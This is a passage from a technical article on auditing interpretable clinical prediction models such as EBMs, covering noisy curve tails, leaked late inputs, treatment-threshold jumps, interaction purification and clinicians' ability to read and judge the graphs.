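At the ends of an axis, a curve may rest on a few dozen people. A rough formula shows how much its height could vary by chance. If n patients have a risk p, the standard error of their log-odds is about

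1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

For a risk of 10%, this gives 0.6 for 30 patients, 0.33 for 100 and 0.1 for 1,000. A fall of 0.2 in a tail of 100 patients could therefore easily be due to chance, but the same fall among several thousand needs an explanation. The formula is only a guide because it ignores the other inputs. However, it needs only the histogram, and it is a useful check on error bars from refitting the model to overlapping samples.

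The written expectation matters more here than elsewhere. In the pneumonia model, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds. Few patients have such a fever, but the rise is large and doctors would predict it. The fall in risk after age 100 is small and contradicts what doctors expect, so it needs much stronger evidence. Data from other hospitals are the best check, because noise is unlikely to produce the same change in the tail twice.

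### Inputs that come too late

Some inputs contain information that nobody has at the moment of prediction. Suppose a model built to predict at admission who will die includes whether the patient saw a palliative care team. Doctors usually call that team once they expect a death, so the input might add 3 to the log-odds, compared with a span of about 0.6 for the pneumonia model's whole age curve. The size of the effect would be the only visible sign of the fault, because the direction would look right and the test AUC would improve.

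Subtler faults leave no sign in the curve. The pneumonia inputs cover the first 48 hours in hospital, so some of the low diastolic pressures that raise the predicted risk may come from patients who arrived with normal blood pressure and were dying by the second day. The curve would still look believable to doctors, but it would overstate how well blood pressure at admission predicts risk.

Late information can also affect the score for missing values. A patient who dies within an hour of arrival may never have a blood test, and a missing result would then raise the predicted risk instead of lowering it.

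An auditor can check whether a curve relies on information recorded after the decision by finding out when staff recorded each input, then refitting the model using only what they knew at the time. If the curve shrinks a great deal, it was relying on later information. If the database does not store times, the auditor has to ask the people who collected the data, and for records from the 1980s, none of them may be available.

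### Dips at round numbers

In MIMIC-II, the predicted risk of death rises at very high systolic blood pressure, but Chang and colleagues found dips near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors treating blood pressure more aggressively once it passes a threshold, so that patients just above the threshold do better than those just below. This is plausible, but they give no treatment records to support it, and guidelines for very high blood pressure more often use thresholds of 180 and 220.

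How staff record measurements could also produce marks at round numbers. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, an analysis of 4.4 million records from Oxford University Hospitals, estimates that staff rounded 2.2% of systolic pressures to the nearest ten and wrongly entered 11.3% of temperatures as exactly 36.0°C. Rounding was more common for older patients, for men, and after a normal set of readings, so patients with a recorded systolic pressure of exactly 200 may differ from those at 198 or 202 for reasons unrelated to treatment.

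The habit was much stronger in the 11 American clinics that *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* describes. When nursing assistants there measured blood pressure by hand, to the nearest even number, 32.8% of readings ended in zero, rather than the expected 20%. With automatic devices, the share fell to 12.4%, close to the expected 10%. But readings of 138, just under the common cut-off of 140, were still too frequent, so the devices had not removed all human influence on the record.

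The width of the dip helps distinguish rounding from a treatment threshold. Rounding affects one exact value, so the curve should recover immediately, and the histogram should show a tall bar there. A treatment threshold should produce a wider dip because it affects everyone above it, at least until the rising danger of the condition outweighs the benefit of the care.

A dip may also come from the fitting method alone. Chang and colleagues kept the real patients of MIMIC-II but replaced their outcomes with ones simulated from a smooth curve for blood pressure. The EBM's curve still had a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The jump and drop can therefore appear when no threshold exists, so on their own they are weak evidence about what doctors do. An auditor can run the same simulation on any suspicious jump.

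### The case that treatment thresholds cause the jumps

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough attempt to connect such marks with treatment. They fitted EBMs to the pneumonia data and to three versions of the MIMIC database, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. They looked for sudden jumps in risk and for places where risk falls although the patient's condition is getting worse.

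In the pneumonia data, risk jumps when systolic pressure drops below 80. It climbs quickly as blood urea rises from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays flat up to 80. Risk falls when creatinine, another sign of failing kidneys, goes above 5 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues show most of these effects only as curves, but they give numbers for the suspicious chronic conditions. A history of chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% (about −0.22 in log-odds) and chronic lung disease by 18%.

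The MIMIC data allowed them to compare older and newer records from the same hospital and, in the newest version, to look at treatments.

| Input | Pattern in the risk of death | Change in newer data | Treatment that increases nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat | Much weaker | None reported |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains | None reported |
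| Sodium | Falls from 150 mEq/L upwards | Still present | Water and electrolytes |
| Creatinine | Highest at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger | Continuous dialysis, from 3 and again from 6 mg/dL |

Simulations that set both the benefit of a treatment and how strictly doctors follow a threshold support the causal explanation. In an invented example, the risk without treatment rises steadily from 10% at a creatinine of 2 to 20% at 4, and treatment brings anyone's risk to 8%. If doctors treat only patients above 3.5, the recorded risk climbs to 17.5% and then drops suddenly to 8%. If they follow the threshold loosely, the sudden drop becomes a rounded hump. The best threshold would be about 1.6, where the risk is the same with or without treatment, so the curve would have no sudden drop. A drop in this example therefore means that doctors start treatment too late, and its size shows how much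 treatment would reduce the risk for patients just below the threshold.

The simulations show that treatment thresholds can produce these shapes, but not that they did so in these hospitals. The better evidence is that treatment rates change near where risk turns down. Even so, more dialysis above a creatinine of 6 does not prove that dialysis caused the lower risk. Many people with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and are stable on regular dialysis, while someone with a creatinine of 4 may have kidneys that are failing this week. If that explains the hump, giving dialysis to more patients at 4 would not lower their risk to that of patients at 8.

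The roundness of the numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. Lengerich and colleagues place the change in the pneumonia curve for blood urea at 40 in one passage and at 35 in another, and treat both as round. If every multiple of five is round, every value is within 2.5 of a round number. The creatinine threshold of 3.5 is more persuasive, because two widely used intensive care scores have a cut-off there.

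The age curve may be smoother in the newest MIMIC data because care improved, because there are more data, or both. The newest version contains about three times as many stays as the oldest, and small jumps due to chance tend to fade as a dataset grows. The versions also cover overlapping years, so a pattern that appears in all three has not been independently confirmed three times.

Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause will require prospective studies. Before then, it would be useful to compare patients just above and just below a threshold whose other recorded characteristics match. If both treatment and death rates differ sharply between the two groups, treatment is the likely reason for the difference in deaths.

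### When a real jump is a bad basis for a prediction

If treatment explains the sodium curve, the model correctly predicts that patients with a sodium level above 155 die less often than patients at 145, even though the higher level is more dangerous.

As with asthma, such a curve may be suitable for predicting risk if care stays the same, but not for deciding who needs attention first. The patient at 155 would rank below the patient at 145 and might lose the treatment that had made the risk low. A new model trained on data that included the resulting deaths might correct the error.

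A jump in care also makes the model less reliable. Two patients with sodium levels of 149 and 151 are almost identical, and a repeat test could swap them, but a sharp step gives them different predicted risks. Another hospital may start treatment at a different level, so the step would be in the wrong place for its patients. And if the original hospital reads the graph, decides that it has been treating people too late and starts at 145, the old model will keep predicting a danger that the hospital has already removed.

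## How should an interaction term be read?

When a model has a heat map for an input, the input's own graph shows only part of its effect. Suppose patients on a drug score 0.3 higher on the drug's graph than patients who don't take it, and the heat map of drug and age lowers this difference by 0.5 in older patients. For older patients, the drug then lowers the log-odds by 0.2, which reduces their predicted risk. An auditor who looked only at the drug's graph would conclude that the drug raises predicted risk for everyone.

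If half the patients are older and the map's effects average to zero across the two age groups, the map must also raise the difference by 0.5 in younger patients, to 0.8. The 0.3 on the drug's graph is then the average of −0.2 and 0.8, and is not the difference in either group.

### Adding the map to both curves

To avoid this mistake, an auditor can add the map's value to the values on both single-input graphs. It is easy to get the sum wrong, even with three numbers. In an illustration by Hsiao and colleagues, one input contributes −0.36, another +0.13 and the heat map for the pair +0.25, with a baseline of zero. They print a total of −0.02 and a probability of 49.5%, so they predict that the event will not happen. The correct total is +0.02, which gives a probability of 50.5% and reverses the prediction.

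In the pneumonia model's term for age and cancer, for example, Caruana and colleagues say that risk is highest for the youngest patients with cancer and declines for those who get cancer later in life, while it rises with age in patients without cancer. They suggest that the youngest patients had childhood cancers that were still not cured by age 18.

Because cancer is a yes-or-no input, an auditor can replace the heat map with two ordinary curves, one for patients with cancer and one for patients without. The curve for patients with cancer is

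f_age(age) + f_cancer(yes) + f_age,cancer(age, yes)

The published graphs allow a rough check of the first part of this sum. The age curve rises by 0.62 between age 50 and age 86. The heat map's colour scale runs from about −0.2 to +0.5, so the map can fall by at most about 0.7 from the youngest cancer patients to the oldest. The curve and the map together would then fall by less than 0.1. The decline with age that Caruana and colleagues describe is therefore in the map, and once the age curve is included, the model may well give old and young cancer patients similar risks, or give the old ones a higher risk.

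The explanation about childhood cancer is hard to test with these data. The 46 inputs include the patient's age on admission but not the age when the cancer began, so an 80-year-old with cancer may have had it for one year or thirty. Most of the patients were between 60 and 90, and Caruana and colleagues do not say how many young patients had cancer.

The pattern could also arise without any difference between childhood and adult cancers, because whether two inputs interact depends on the scale used to measure risk. Suppose cancer adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk, taking a young patient from 2% to 12% and an old one from 15% to 25%. The young patient's log-odds rise by 1.9 and the old patient's by 0.64, so a model that works in log-odds needs an interaction term to represent an effect that is constant in percentage points. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*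 (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses the mathematical version, in which the product of two inputs contains an interaction but the logarithm of that product is a sum and contains none. An auditor should convert a few cells of the heat map into risks before looking for a biological reason for the pattern.

### One model, several sets of graphs

Different combinations of curves and maps can also produce the same predictions. Suppose the log-odds are 1 when conditions A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to write this is as a single interaction term, the product of A and B. Condition A then has no graph of its own, and a reader might conclude that it has no effect without B.

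The model can also be written with a graph for each condition. The table shows two such versions along with the product. B's graph is the same as A's in every row.

| Version | Baseline | A absent / present | Map: neither | Map: only one | Map: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product only | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Purified, all four combinations equally common | 0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
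| Purified, A and B each present in 10% of patients, independently | 0.01 | −0.01 / +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.81 |

In the second row, a patient with both conditions gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, and a patient with only A gets 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The third row gives the same totals. The three versions make identical predictions, so no test on patients could distinguish them, but a reader could draw different conclusions about A from each.

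A reader also can't tell much from the map alone about how two conditions work together. If either condition were enough to raise the log-odds to 1, the purified single-input graphs in the second row would stay the same, the baseline would be 0.75 and the map's signs would flip. The interaction is therefore the same size whether both conditions are needed or either is enough, although the two cases are medically very different.

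### How purification works

Purification moves everything that a single-input curve could carry out of the heat map and into that curve. Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of inputs can account for. For a heat map this means that the weighted average of every row and every column must be zero:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(i, j) = 0 for every row i, and Σᵢ wᵢⱼ f(i, j) = 0 for every column j

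Here f(i, j) is the map's value in one cell and wᵢⱼ is the share of patients in that cell. This condition is stricter than centring, which only sets the average of the whole map to zero. A centred map can still have a row in which every cell is high, and that row's average belongs on the curve of the input that defines the row.

The algorithm is simple enough to do by hand. For the product of A and B, with all four combinations equally common, it goes as follows:

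1. Average each row. The row for A absent contains 0 and 0, with an average of 0. The row for A present contains 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5.
2. Subtract each average from its row and add it to A's graph. A's graph now has 0 for absent and 0.5 for present, and the second row of the map has become −0.5 and +0.5.
3. Do the same for the columns. Their averages are −0.25 and +0.25, which go to B's graph. The map now contains +0.25 where A and B agree and −0.25 where they differ.
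4. Repeat the first three steps until every row and column averages zero. Here one pass is enough.
5. Centre the single-input graphs and add what they lose to the baseline. A's graph becomes −0.25 and +0.25, and the baseline becomes 0.25.

Each step adds to one term exactly what it takes from another, so no patient's prediction changes. When the weights are unequal, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm may need several passes. In simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, the first pass moved almost everything.

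The result depends on the weights. In the second row of the table, having A rather than not having it adds 0.5 on A's graph, but in the third row it adds only 0.1. The graph averages over patients with and without B, and A makes no difference to those without B, so its average effect is small when B is rare. A hospital with many B patients and a hospital with few could therefore purify the same model and get different graphs for A.

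Lengerich and colleagues compare three ways to weight the cells: equally, by the number of training patients in each, and by the sum of these two weights, so that empty cells still count a little. They argue that the right weights are the true distribution of patients, which a developer can only estimate. For an audit, the natural choice is the population in which the hospital will use the model. Equal weights are a poor choice when some combinations hardly ever occur, because a newborn on a drug for dementia would count as much as an 80-year-old on it.

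### What purification changed in real models

The experiments compare GA2Ms with ordinary boosted trees limited to two inputs per tree. The boosted trees fit single effects and interactions at the same time, so purification moves more between the two. One test used COMPAS, a score that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Before purification, many of the boosted trees' single-input effects ran opposite to those in the other models. Afterwards, the models' effects agreed much better. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive houses in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error and showed that it had come from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

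GA2Ms need less correction because the software fits the single-input curves first. In a GA2M of intensive care deaths in the MIMIC-III data, purification made no visible difference to the age curve. It changed the blood urea curve a good deal, because blood urea takes part in many interactions, and near a value of 50 the curve's shape depended on the weights. Anyone looking for treatment thresholds on this curve, as Lengerich and other colleagues later did, would need to know whether the model had been purified, and with what weights.

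Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. The jaggedness came from the interaction terms, where it had been harder to see, and Lengerich and colleagues take it as a sign that the maps contained a lot of noise.

Purification can resolve some of the contradictions that critics point out in these models. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which both single-input graphs slope downwards, while the interaction term, which equals the smaller of the two inputs, rises. Each input appears from its own graph to lower the prediction, yet raising both together raises it. If the inputs were independent, purification would move part of the interaction into the graphs, and both would then slope upwards over most of their range. But the inputs in the example have a correlation of 0.9, and purification cannot determine how much of the prediction to attribute to each when they are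 so strongly correlated.

### How the software finds pairs

An auditor sees heat maps only for the pairs of inputs that the software selected, usually with the FAST method of Lou and colleagues. FAST starts with the residuals from the single-input curves. For each pair, it makes one cut on each input, dividing the patients into four groups, such as under and over 50, with and without cancer. It predicts the average residual in each group and measures the remaining squared error. It tries every position for the two cuts and uses the lowest error as the pair's score. Lou and colleagues divided each input into eight ranges, which leaves only 49 ways to place the cuts, so ranking all the pairs is very quick. In their test on 10,000 simulated cases, it took less than a second, while the slowest rival method took almost a week.

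That test used a formula with 11 true pairs. FAST put ten of them at the top of its list but ranked a false pair above the eleventh, which had a very weak effect. On a harder problem with 100 inputs and 1,000 interactions, FAST needed about a million cases to rank pairs fairly well, and it did badly when there were fewer cases than pairs. The pneumonia model had about ten training patients for each possible pair. The readmission model had far fewer patients than its roughly 7.8 million possible pairs, which gives reason to doubt many of the 500 pairs it included.

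Lou and colleagues argue that a few false pairs do little harm. They made an irrelevant input correlate with one that took part in a real interaction, which led FAST to propose a false pair. When they fitted the model with both pairs, the false one soon lost most of its weight. This protects the predictions, but an auditor still has to read the extra map and may invent a medical reason for it.

### Do the same pairs turn up again?

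Two studies from 2026 suggest that the list of pairs is much less stable than the predictions. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) tested FAST with an EBM on simulated data with 20,000 cases and 50 inputs, using the error on held-out data to choose how many pairs to keep, up to a limit of 20. When three pairs truly interacted, FAST found all three every time but also kept 17 false ones. When no inputs interacted, it added at least one pair in 30% of runs, or 60% when some inputs were correlated. On ten standard test functions, it found 90% of the true pairs, but about half of the pairs it listed were false.

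Most of the false pairs (83%) included one input with an effect of its own. The input's curve had not fully captured that effect, and the heat map helped fill in the rest. Purification should return much of such a map to the curve and leave the map nearly blank. It therefore makes sense to purify the maps before ranking them by size, which Lou and colleagues measure as the standard deviation of the term across patients.

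In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), including Caruana and Lengerich, tested the stability of interaction selection. They used FAST to choose eight pairs from 500 cases, then repeated the choice with fewer cases. With 400 cases, only 60% of the pairs were the same, and with 100 cases, 58% were. These figures overstate the method's stability because the datasets had at most nine inputs. Nine inputs make 36 pairs, so two random choices of eight would share 22% of them on average. With six inputs, they would share more than half. Hospital datasets are usually larger, and a strong interaction should be selected again in a new sample more often than these averages suggest, but an auditor should not assume that the eighth pair on a list reflects more than chance.

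A better check is to fit the model twice on separate groups of patients and compare the maps. Gao and Sun propose a formal version that keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces enough of the first model's pattern. On data with three true interactions, it returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs. On French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand. It reproduced only 3% for the fifth strongest, vehicle age and region, so a map that looks strong can be almost entirely an accident of the sample.

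A map that appears in both models may still be misleading. In simulations with highly correlated inputs, the method usually kept two false pairs along with the true one, because both models had learned the same substitutes for it.

### What a model of pairs leaves out

If the software leaves out a pair, the model adds the two inputs' separate effects. The pneumonia model does this for all but 10 of its possible pairs. If asthma were dangerous in older patients and harmless in younger ones, but the software had left out the pair of asthma and age, the asthma graph would show one average effect and the auditor could not tell from it that the effect varied with age. When doctors expect a particular interaction, the developer should add that pair by hand, whatever its rank.

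Effects that need three inputs are missing. Suppose that three conditions together raise the log-odds by 1, but any one or two of them have no effect. If each condition independently affects one patient in ten, the best approximation using single inputs and pairs, measured by average squared error, adds only about 0.27 instead of 1 for patients with all three. Only one patient in a thousand has all three, so the AUC would barely change. Jia and colleagues tried to find such effects by extracting interactions of up to three inputs from TabPFN, a large model trained in advance on artificial tables. Adding these interactions to EBMs improved predictions more on average than adding FAST's pairs, although some of the gain may have come from better pairs. A three-way term is also much harder to read, because it needs a separate heat map for each value of the third input.

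Even a pair on the list may have very few patients in some cells of its map. A map with 64 ranges on each axis has 4,096 cells, which leaves an average of about 2.5 patients per cell in the pneumonia training data. The fitted trees merge neighbouring cells, but a corner of the map may still depend on a few patients, and the pneumonia heat maps have no error bars to show where this happens. The auditor has to count both the patients and the outcomes in any region that looks odd.

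In the earthquake model of Hsiao and colleagues, one region of a heat map subtracts 0.7 where groundwater is shallow and shaking is violent, even though engineers expect the most damage there. Only 35 sites were in that region, and the ground had spread at 2 of them. At the overall rate of 42%, about 15 should have spread, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the sites were independent. Hsiao and colleagues again suspect an unmeasured factor such as soil type. Neighbouring sites may well share the same soil, and the 35 would then amount to far fewer independent observations. The same problem can arise in a hospital if the patients in one region of a map all came from a single ward.

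## Can clinicians read the graphs, and do they agree on what to reject?

Inspecting a model requires readers who know medicine and can follow the graphs. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany. The doctors read most of the graphs correctly but hardly agreed on which ones the model should keep.

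### Twelve doctors and eight graphs

Hegselmann and colleagues fitted a GA2M to 14,681 intensive care stays in the MIMIC-III database. It predicted death in hospital from the average and standard deviation of each of 17 measurements over the first 48 hours of intensive care. The model had 34 curves and 34 heat maps, too many for a questionnaire, so a machine-learning researcher and two doctors picked eight graphs. They chose one that agreed with medical knowledge and one that contradicted it from each of four types: curves for an average, curves for a standard deviation, heat maps of two averages, and heat maps of an average and a standard deviation.

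The participants watched a ten-minute video and then filled in a questionnaire, with interactive versions of the graphs on a screen. For each graph, they read off the risk at a given value, found a value with a given risk, and answered yes or no to between three and five statements, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They also decided whether to include the graph in the model, and rated how certain they were that they understood it.

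| Group | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly | Agreement on what to keep (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with a scientific background (4) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Specialists (4) | 1.00 | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| Residents (4) | 0.84 | 0.78 | −0.12 |
| All twelve | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

Guessing would get half of the 360 yes/no answers right. If the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 0.83 means they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. Hegselmann and colleagues give a margin of ±0.02, but they calculated it as if the answers were independent. Twelve volunteers from one department gave 30 answers each, so the margin for doctors in general must be wider.

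The median certainty rating was "Certain", the second highest of seven levels, although the average doctor got about five of the 30 statements wrong. The doctors with a scientific background were more certain than the specialists but scored lower. With four people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat a reader's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

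On the yes/no statements, the doctors did about as well with heat maps as with curves, and about as well with graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as with the others. Reading values was hardest on the curves for standard deviations. The curves for averages should have been the easiest, but the residents were rather uncertain about them, perhaps because those curves came first in the questionnaire.

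When asked what made the graphs hard to read, the doctors most often mentioned faint heat maps without sharp borders and risks that fluctuated with small changes in the input (seven comments each). Others complained of bins too narrow to see and of odd behaviour at extreme values. Some of this was avoidable, since the researchers had put the curves and heat maps on the same risk scale, which made the maps faint, and had kept the default of 256 bins. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) found that, in ratings of 144 graphs by 57 participants, more kinks in a curve predicted more reported mental effort, though people who report more effort don't necessarily make more errors.

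An audit requires a better understanding of the graphs than this questionnaire tested. A doctor can compare the risks at breathing rates of 30 and 35 without knowing what a unit on the vertical axis means. The questionnaire labelled the scores as base-10 log-odds, but the model's baseline (−2.48, or a risk of 7.71%) fits natural logarithms. If the label was wrong, a doctor who believed it would have thought that a score of 0.15 raised the odds by 41% instead of 16%, and none of the questions would have revealed the mistake. The researchers also left out the histograms and error bars for simplicity, so the doctors could not tell whether a strange stretch of curve was based on few patients or many.

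### Why the doctors disagreed about what to keep

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among reviewers with the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the twelve doctors it was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. For doctors with a scientific background it was 0.21, but the interval, from −0.21 to 0.52, is too wide to show whether they agreed more than they would by chance.

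Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the low agreement to different standards. Some doctors kept most graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. If six doctors had kept all eight graphs and the other six had rejected exactly the four that contradicted medical knowledge, alpha would have been about 0.28, well above the observed interval. Either the strict doctors rejected nearly everything, or the doctors also disagreed about which graphs were wrong.

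The researchers had expected low agreement because the question was so open. Doctors were asked only whether they would include the graph for predicting death in hospital, and were not told what the hospital would do with the prediction. Whether a curve like the one for asthma is acceptable depends on that use, so two doctors who imagined different uses could both have had good reasons for their answers. A hospital that asks its reviewers the same open question should expect answers to vary by reviewer.

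Physicians may show a similar split between understanding and judgement when they review text. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated computer-generated health summaries. They agreed moderately on relevance (an intraclass correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation was −0.09 for whether the reasoning was justifiable. The correlation also falls when all the summaries get similar ratings, so −0.09 may exaggerate the disagreement.

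### A review that removed 18 graphs

Two years later, many of the same researchers had clinicians review a whole model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues fitted an EBM to 15,589 intensive care stays at the Münster hospital between 2006 and 2019. It predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within three days, which happened after 5.7% of stays. The data provided 1,423 inputs, so the researchers cut the model down to 80 curves and five heat maps before the review.

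Three people reviewed these graphs: a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem, then discussed each graph and decided on it together. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per graph.

| Problem | Graphs with the problem | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
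| Effect cannot be clearly determined | 17 | 10 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Reproduces unequal care | 0 | 0 |

Some graphs had more than one problem. In all, the team found problems in 33 of the 85 graphs and removed 18. Seven of the 13 graphs that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. The team had decided to remove a graph only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, which is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement. Hegselmann and colleagues expected that different reviewers would often disagree about which graphs to remove, but no second team reviewed the model. The published record is also inconsistent. It shows the curves for hematocrit and for variation in carbon dioxide as examples of removed graphs, but the full list of terms marks both as kept.

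The most convincing discovery concerned partial thromboplastin time, a test of how quickly blood clots. One curve assigned a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team realised from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the old pattern would not hold for new patients. They removed all five curves based on this test. They could not have discovered the change from knowledge of blood clotting alone, which is a good reason to include someone who knows how the hospital collects its data.

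The team also removed all five heat maps, although these were the model's five most important terms. The team could describe the patterns in the maps but could not work out what those patterns meant for patients.

How much the review reduced accuracy depends on the model chosen for comparison. The researchers' main score was the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which suits rare outcomes. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.06 here.

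| Model | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM with all 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM with 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| EBM with 80 curves and 5 heat maps, as reviewed | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| EBM with the 67 curves left after review | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with all 1,423 inputs | 0.123 | 0.665 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that the review improved performance, which is true compared with the 85-graph model that the team reviewed. But the model had done better with only its 80 curves, before the researchers added the heat maps, and a developer could have dropped the heat maps based on the test results alone. Compared with the 80-curve model, the review lowered the PR-AUC by 0.011 and left the AUC almost unchanged. Most of these scores varied by about 0.02 to 0.03 between refits, so the review probably did little harm to performance. The data are not enough to tell whether it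 did any, or whether the removed graphs would have harmed anyone.

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that tested clinicians on shape functions. Recent studies of clinicians mostly cover other questions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians accepted a system's advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values, which is an improvement only if the advice is right. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* tested how well 206 clinicians understood three SHAP displays, and in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 clinicians compared scoring systems. Some clinicians may not see inspection as their job. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), an obstetrician thought one module of a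 readable tool was better suited to "model validation by engineers" than to decisions about patients.

### Data scientists and planted faults

The Münster studies had no list of known faults, so we can't know how many the doctors missed. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues built six common problems into an exercise for eleven data scientists at a large technology company. The participants examined a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used GAM graphs from InterpretML and five used SHAP displays of a boosted-tree model. The researchers counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

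The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, and finding two of them hardly depended on the graphs. Ten people doubted that a model from 1994 would work today, but the researchers had asked them about that directly. Eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were in the data, such as three different labels for federal employees, and participants found these only 11 times out of a possible 44.

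One of these problems resembled the filled-in P/F ratios in MIMIC-II. Kaur and colleagues had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the age curve. Four of the eleven participants questioned the spike. Another noticed but accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, randomly assigning them to GAM or SHAP displays and to correct or scrambled versions. The scrambled versions showed the least important inputs as the most important. Participants with GAMs read the displays more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP, and they had less confidence in the model when the display was scrambled. Yet scrambling did not significantly change how ready for use people thought the model was, and only 18% of all participants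 rated its readiness low. Only 2% could accurately say what the score axis on an input's graph represented. Participants with more experience and better reading scores were less willing to use the model.

Data scientists are imperfect stand-ins for clinicians. They should be better than most doctors at spotting duplicated labels and filled-in averages, so their poor results suggest that doctors may miss such faults too. But doctors would bring knowledge of disease to a medical model, whereas having an opinion about age and income takes no special expertise. So 11 out of 44 is not a good estimate of how many faults a clinical team would find.

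### Does a readable model help people notice its mistakes?

Some people hope that readable models will also protect patients after deployment, because a doctor can overrule a prediction that rests on bad reasoning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a version of this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. They all saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's formula.

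People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following it when it was right and worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than those who did not. The effect was modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, as estimated from the published test statistics.

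Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the strange apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed a random half of 800 participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

The participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, and no patient was at risk. The results cast some doubt on whether a busy doctor will catch a model's errors because its terms are on the screen, but they are much weaker evidence about a planned audit. The researchers had done something like an audit themselves. They designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it added to the price for bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with an unreadable model.

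### Can experts explain any curve?

Experts' approval of a graph is worthless as evidence if they can find a reason for any curve they see. All these groups showed signs of this problem. The Münster team of 2022 reported that its members tended to construct explanations without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when a graph was hard to interpret. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one participant approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. An inheritance might make someone richer, but it is a poor explanation of yearly income.

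Still, readers do not accept every curve, and the important question is how often they resist a bad one. The Münster team found 17 graphs it could not interpret, and admitted it could not explain a peak at age 60 in a curve it kept. Four of the eleven data scientists questioned the spike at 38, and scrambled displays lowered people's confidence in the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that one graph in five is faulty, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the sound graphs but finds reasons to approve 60% of the faulty ones. Then 14% of the approved graphs are faulty, not much below the original 20%, while half of the rejected graphs are faulty. Explaining curves after the fact therefore weakens approval as evidence more than it weakens rejection, and a rejected graph deserves investigation even if the reviewer often explains faults away.

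None of the studies measured these rates for clinicians. It would not be hard to show doctors a mix of real curves and curves turned upside down, without saying which were which, and compare how often they approved each kind.

### Better ways to run a review

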